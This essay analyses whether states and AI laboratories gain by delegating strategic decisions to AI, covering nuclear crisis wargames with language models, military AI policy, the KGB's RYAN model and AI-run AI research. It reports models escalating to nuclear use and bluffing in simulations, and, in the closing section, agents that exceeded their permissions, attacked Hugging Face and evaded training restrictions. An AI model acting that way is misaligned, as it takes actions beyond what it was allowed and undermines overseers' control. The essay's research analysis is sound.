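Governments also make strategic decisions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether to treat a rival's troop movements as an exercise or the start of an invasion. Imagine two nuclear-armed states, Cedar and Rowan. Cedar lets an AI system choose how to respond to Rowan in a crisis. Rowan's leaders take advice from a similar system but decide for themselves. Cedar has made much the same choice as Alder, but it is taking a different kind of risk.

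When many battery makers delegate, some may go bankrupt while a lucky one survives and leads the market. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so if Cedar alone delegates, there is no large group of similar states in which one might get lucky. Cedar's citizens can't spread their risk over many countries, and if Cedar fails, nobody can found a replacement the following year.

Birch might profit if Alder went bankrupt, but Rowan would gain nothing if Cedar's system started a nuclear war between them. Suppose each state that delegates adds a 1% chance of such a war every year. The chance of war within twenty years is then 18% if only Cedar delegates and 33% if both do. Rowan can remove almost half the risk by keeping its leaders in charge, but not the rest. As in the race model discussed earlier, caution is less rewarding when both sides would suffer the disaster.

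Cedar would also learn very little from experience. If its system adds a 1% risk of war each year, Cedar still has an 82% chance of going twenty years without a war. To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 years without one. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there has never been a nuclear war between states to learn from.

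Unlike Alder, which can't stop Birch from copying it, Cedar could use a lead to attack or threaten Rowan before Rowan catches up. A two-year lead that would leave a firm 17% larger could decide a war, so being cautious also carries a risk of ruin. Nuclear weapons limit this advantage, though, because even a much weaker Rowan could destroy Cedar's cities if some of Rowan's missiles survived the first attack.

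### The official case for speed

The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, argued for moving early in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. It describes military AI as a race and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove.

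One of the memorandum's seven main projects will develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support", from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memorandum supports adopting AI early but doesn't order commanders to hand strategic decisions to these agents. Early adoption could still lead to delegation if officers have too little time to question what the agents recommend.

The memorandum doesn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk it compares. The comparison may be right for a program that schedules aircraft repairs, where mistakes soon show up and mechanics can correct them. It is much harder to defend for a system that interprets a rival's nuclear alert. The 30-day target also makes it difficult to build a track record, because each new model may behave differently from the last.

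The memorandum calls for field experiments and for measures of how AI affects missions and how fast units adopt it. Experiments can show within days whether a drone finds its targets, but not whether a threat would have made another government back down.

Chinese official statements are also ambitious, though more general. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. But a December 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI urged states not to seek absolute military advantage and to keep weapons under human control. None of these statements claims that moving slowly is more dangerous than using a badly aligned system.

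Both governments have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this commitment. The commitment doesn't cover the many earlier decisions that could bring a crisis to that point.

### Fear of the other side's machines

Cedar's leaders might delegate because of what they believe about Rowan, even if neither country's system is any good. Satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether a general or a program makes the decisions. Suppose Cedar's leaders think that facing a rival with a faster, fully delegated system would do them 100 units of harm, and that delegating would prevent this harm but cause 20 units through mistakes. They should delegate if they think there is more than a 20% chance that Rowan has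 done so. This calculation doesn't depend on how well Rowan's system really works. A public announcement that speed wins could be enough to push Cedar's estimate above 20%.

Delegation may also save less time than Cedar expects. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog collected. According to two of them, cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Malicious code can cross a network in seconds, but governments may spend months getting access to a target and deciding what they want from an attack. A state whose AI system chooses a strategy in one second must still wait for allies to agree, troops to move and the enemy to respond.

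It is also unclear whether faster AI would favour whoever attacks first. Lohn finds that cyber conflict has too many aspects for AI to favour either attackers or defenders in all of them. Cyber defence is still one of the better cases for delegating to AI, because people can't approve every response to an attack that spreads in seconds, and defenders soon see whether they have stopped it.

### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

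The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. Decisions also require data and judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. Both become more valuable as prediction gets easier, just as cheap printers increase the demand for ink.

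For example, say Cedar's system predicts a 10% chance that Rowan is about to attack. If Cedar's leaders think a missed attack would be twenty times as bad as a false alarm, they should raise the alert at any probability above about 5%. If they think it would be only twice as bad, they should wait until the probability reaches about 33%. The same forecast leads to opposite decisions, and even with a better forecasting system, the leaders would still have to judge how much worse a missed attack would be.

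Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where armed forces have good data and a clear aim. Strategy often lacks both, because enemies hide what they are doing and leaders disagree about what they want. Enemies will also try to corrupt the data an AI system uses. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring confusion and arguments within armed forces more often than quick victories.

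They wrote before ChatGPT, and current language models do more than predict. A model can compare a missed attack with a false alarm and give reasons for ranking one as worse. In a simulation in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models bluffed, protected their reputations and exploited their opponents' expectations. If machines can supply judgment as well as prediction, judgment may become easier to obtain too.

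But Cedar needs a system that shares its priorities. Payne gave different models the same briefings, and their priorities seemed to differ. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 tried to avoid escalation even while it was losing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a high risk of escalation in order to win. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that telling a model to simulate pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. So Cedar could describe its leaders' values in detail and still get the values that a developer had trained into the model. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Judgment may be easy to obtain, but a state can't assume that it will reflect the state's own values.

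### Early wargames

Researchers use wargames to study how AI would handle a real crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, or 150 runs in total. In each run, the same model controlled all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. It could choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

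Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score for escalation:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping things as they are | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

Even in a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear, or 1.2 per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7% of the time. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and escalation was often sudden.

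These models are now very old. The study is still useful because later models, which were much more capable, also escalated.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement. It chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

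The last column of the table shows how often each model reached 450 on Payne's escalation scale, the level he defines as tactical nuclear use. Only that column includes games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
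| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use by at least one side in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high. A threat of strategic attack scores 850, so a game with such a threat would pass the 450 threshold for tactical use even if nobody had used a weapon. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

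Each nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, so a player that made ten would have a 40% to 80% chance of at least one accident. Delegating to a system that always stopped short of all-out war would therefore not be enough to prevent such a war.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. After a nuclear move, including a threat, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

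A good record can be misleading, as GPT-5.2 showed in one game with a deadline. It held back for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened, and had predicted a conventional attack. Cedar could misjudge its own system in the same way if it had only seen that system in crises without a deadline.

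The games also suggest that the result of delegating depends on which system the other side uses. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These are single games in different scenarios, so they are very weak evidence.

### What simulated escalation can show

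The rules of Payne's game made a bold strategist likely to beat a cautious one, so Claude's six wins may only show that it was good at that game. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and it gained more if the gap was larger. A big enough lead ended the game, so a model had to escalate to win. The rules also counted all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, whereas a real state could fire back afterwards.

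*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in an even more artificial situation. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none and couldn't retaliate. The model was told that the country's leaders expected to win, and its instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models usually launched one in every language.

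Touchent then gave Claude the English instructions with an extra line telling it which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the line had raised the English rate from 40% to 93%, so a small change in wording affected the launch rate about as much as a change of language.

Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a whole game. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of these prompts, so Cedar might get a different strategy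 just by asking again.

Some inconsistency is reasonable when two options are almost equally good, and Jensen and colleagues didn't mark any answer as correct. But Cedar's leaders would need to know what they had delegated to, and they couldn't learn that from one successful rehearsal.

The simulations don't show that AI is more dangerous than human leaders. Payne's games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. It found considerable agreement between them overall but significant differences in particular actions. Real leaders may also behave differently from experts in a game, because they would face the consequences.

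Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats believable. Private doubts seldom reach the training data. If this explanation is right, better training data might make models more restrained, but their behavior in a real crisis would still be hard to predict.

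Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that AI systems already advise strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Rivera and colleagues worried that leaders might come to approve such advice with little thought. If Rowan's leaders did this, Rowan would have delegated in practice while still believing that its leaders were in charge.

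### The KGB's computer model

The Soviet Union used a computer to help judge the danger of nuclear war more than forty years ago. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers to prioritise looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Under the programme, called RYAN, officers abroad had to watch for clues such as lights left on at night in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks.

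The best-known description of the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015. According to the board, the model compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The KGB chose factors it thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

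The model set American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 its score had reportedly fallen to 45. This account relies on American intelligence sources, so some details may be wrong.

The model measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack, so its users had to assume that the United States would be more tempted to strike as the Soviet Union grew weaker. That assumption is doubtful, because a country with a score of 45 could still have enough missiles to destroy its attacker. Nobody could test the warning level of 40, because the attack it was meant to predict had never happened.

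Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that officers abroad sent in alarming information even when they didn't believe it, because Moscow had asked for it. Their superiors could then read those reports as evidence that the danger was real. An AI system that learned from such reports would also overestimate the danger, however well it analysed them.

The KGB sent the model's results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, but it isn't clear how much its members relied on them. This matters for understanding November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also thinks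 the danger was serious.

Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the Soviet Union's former allies. He argues that Soviet leaders didn't expect an attack during the exercise and that RYAN was still under development. Records from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, show the KGB still expanding the programme in the following years.

If Miles is right that there was little panic, the computer can't have contributed much. Even if Soviet leaders were afraid, as Jones argues, they had plenty of other reasons to be, including the American missiles about to arrive in West Germany. Historians haven't traced any Soviet military order in 1983 to the computer's score.

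## Could AI-run AI research make an early lead permanent?

AI systems now help develop their successors, which the KGB's computer model couldn't do. An AI laboratory that delegates well might therefore gain something that Alder can't. If an AI system chooses good directions for AI research, the laboratory gets a better system, which may then choose even better directions. A good research split gives Alder better batteries, but it doesn't make Alder's system better at choosing next year's split.

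Suppose two AI laboratories, Elm and Fir, each need 12 months to develop their next model. Elm lets its AI system decide which research to pursue, while people decide at Fir. Each new model cuts the time needed for the following one by 20% at Elm and by 10% at Fir. Elm finishes its second model about five weeks before Fir, and its fifth almost nine months before Fir. By the time Fir finishes its fifth model, Elm has nearly finished its eighth.

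Fir would also find it harder to catch up than Birch would, because Elm could use an unreleased model to build its next one. Fir would be using open models, which are about four months behind. If Fir took a year to notice that Elm's method worked and copy it, Elm could have advanced one or two generations in that time.

AI-run AI research is the strongest case for a lasting advantage from early delegation. The case holds only if Elm's system chooses research better than Fir's people do and each improvement speeds up the next, even though researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

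### Tasks with quick checks

A computer can score some AI research within hours. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) trying to speed up the code that trains a model can time the code before and after its changes. AI has improved quickly at this kind of work. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which its models' speed-up of training code rose from 3 times to 52 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in another scored test, nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

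Fir can use these abilities as easily as Elm. If an agent makes the training code twice as fast and the tests confirm it, Fir's people can approve the change without trusting the agent's judgment. Delegating gives Elm an advantage only on questions that no quick test can settle, such as which idea deserves the next six months of work or when to give up on a project.

Anthropic tested its models on such choices using 129 cases in which its researchers had taken a detour. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But using only cases in which people had already gone wrong favours the AI. If two equally good researchers each choose well 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the second will seem better in 80% of the cases where the first chose badly. The rise from 50% to 64% is more informative, because the older models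 had the same advantage.

### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could take on a whole research project. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

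The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was deciding what to do. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. They then presented these weak negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

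The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed better data or a different approach. Elm's system might likewise recognise that a research programme is in trouble and continue with it anyway.

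Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have released stronger models since. A laboratory also may not need publishable papers. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the laboratories' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving a measured score. If most of it comes from improving measured scores, AI could greatly speed up AI research without ever becoming a good judge of what to study. Fir would then lose little by keeping people in charge of its research directions.

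### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Those models may overstate Claude's share. If Claude led only 5% of the work and the models wrongly credited it with a fifth of the rest, they would report 24%. But the same error rate would have produced a much higher figure in February, so the rise is probably real unless the error rate also rose. Claude can also lead a project that people chose for it, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude decides what Anthropic should study.

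In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a whole day on an hour-long job still adds a full day to the total.

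The agents also needed a lot of help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of their successes involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text they produced was high-level planning, though this could understate their influence, since a decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so by its own account it is more like Fir than Elm.

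The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few people comfortable running many agents and a majority who use them sparingly and hesitantly. Fir, like Birch, might therefore need time to learn its rival's working methods.

More work by AI hasn't produced an equal increase in research speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic likewise reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

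Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Both figures could be right, because research includes steps that AI hasn't sped up. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Coding now takes 15% of the original time, the other work still takes 40%, and the whole project is about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code is now the slowest step. The staff's estimate may also be too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that staff find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

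The delay in code review is a real argument for Elm. If agents write code faster than Fir's people can read it, Fir must either slow down or accept some of it unread. But Fir can run tests on code and have people read only the riskiest parts. It has no similar shortcut for checking a decision about what to study for the next year.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model when AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power. They focus on algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory needs only a third as much computing power to train an equally good model, its efficiency has tripled. Better efficiency produces more capable AI, which adds to the laboratory's research effort, which produces still better efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if

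r × u × k > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and k converts efficiency gains into points on that index. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that r is about 1. Judging by past models, k is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is more than about 0.15, because a 15% increase in research effort is just enough to produce another point.

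Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Each one-point gain would then lead to only about 0.6 points of further gain, so the extra gains would shrink toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If AI has made research less than twice as fast, each point added less than 4.5%.

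The same threshold determines whether one laboratory's lead in efficiency over another with equal staff and computing power grows or shrinks. The lead grows above the threshold and gradually shrinks in proportion below it. It shrinks even if the follower copies nothing, because new improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Elm and Fir were both above the threshold in the example, because each new model took less time than the last.

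The conclusion that laboratories are below the threshold depends on rough figures. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. They expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did, so an average since February 2025 could understate the current effect.

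Even if an acceleration starts, it may not last. Suppose training a model takes 50 units of computing power for one process and 50 for another, and AI can improve only the first. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, but no further improvement could bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help most where checking is easy. Elm might pull ahead on tasks that are quick to check, then stall on the others while Fir caught up.

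Full automation wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor. That successor might still need scarce chips for its experiments, or its ideas might bring diminishing returns. But METR notes that AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power.

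A leader can also pull ahead through money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train better models. This loop would work just as well if people made every research decision, so a laboratory that stayed ahead wouldn't necessarily owe its lead to delegating decisions to AI.

### How long do leads last?

So far, individual models haven't kept the lead for long. Epoch AI tracked which released model had the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at 98 days.

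These figures count models, though, not companies. OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini in first place, so the company led for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI was also ahead for most of April 2025 to June 2026, though its leading model kept changing. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead in over a year.

That lead was only one point, 161 to 160. Epoch AI's table for its study of turnover puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead, at 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in, and the error range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 158 to 170, so the scores do not reliably show which of the top two is better.

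Other rankings put different companies first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other, with Anthropic first and OpenAI fourth. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

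National leads have lasted longer. A country can stay ahead even when rivals within it overtake each other every few weeks. Every model to top the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI-run research were already making leads grow, that rise should be speeding up. But the index covers only released models, and a laboratory could have a much stronger private model, which it would use for research.

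We can't infer the effect of delegation from the short leads or the steady growth. The laboratories differ in staff, data and computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their use of agents at about the same time. Progress sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. No known laboratory like Elm exists to compare with the rest. If OpenAI stays ahead while its people set the priorities, we still won't know what would happen if its AI set them.

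### When agents exceed their authority

A laboratory that relies on agents can also lose time when they exceed their permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

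Two weeks is more than a quarter of a typical model's time at the top of the index. But the pause didn't leave all of OpenAI's chips idle. In August, the company restricted its Astra models further because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the Astra models' use of computing power fell by 59%, while other models' use rose by 17%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so total use dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power will move to other uses when new controls restrict one kind of work. A pause may therefore slow a laboratory's progress on its best model without stopping its research.

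Later setbacks may cause longer delays. In September, after another agent got around restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, with no fixed end date. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A two-month delay is enough to lose the lead to a rival seven weeks behind.

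OpenAI had given these agents much narrower tasks than choosing its research priorities, and they exceeded the limits of those tasks. The incidents therefore don't show that AI would choose research badly. But Elm would have to give its system far more authority, including control over experiments and computing power, and would need to know that the system would stay within its remaining limits.
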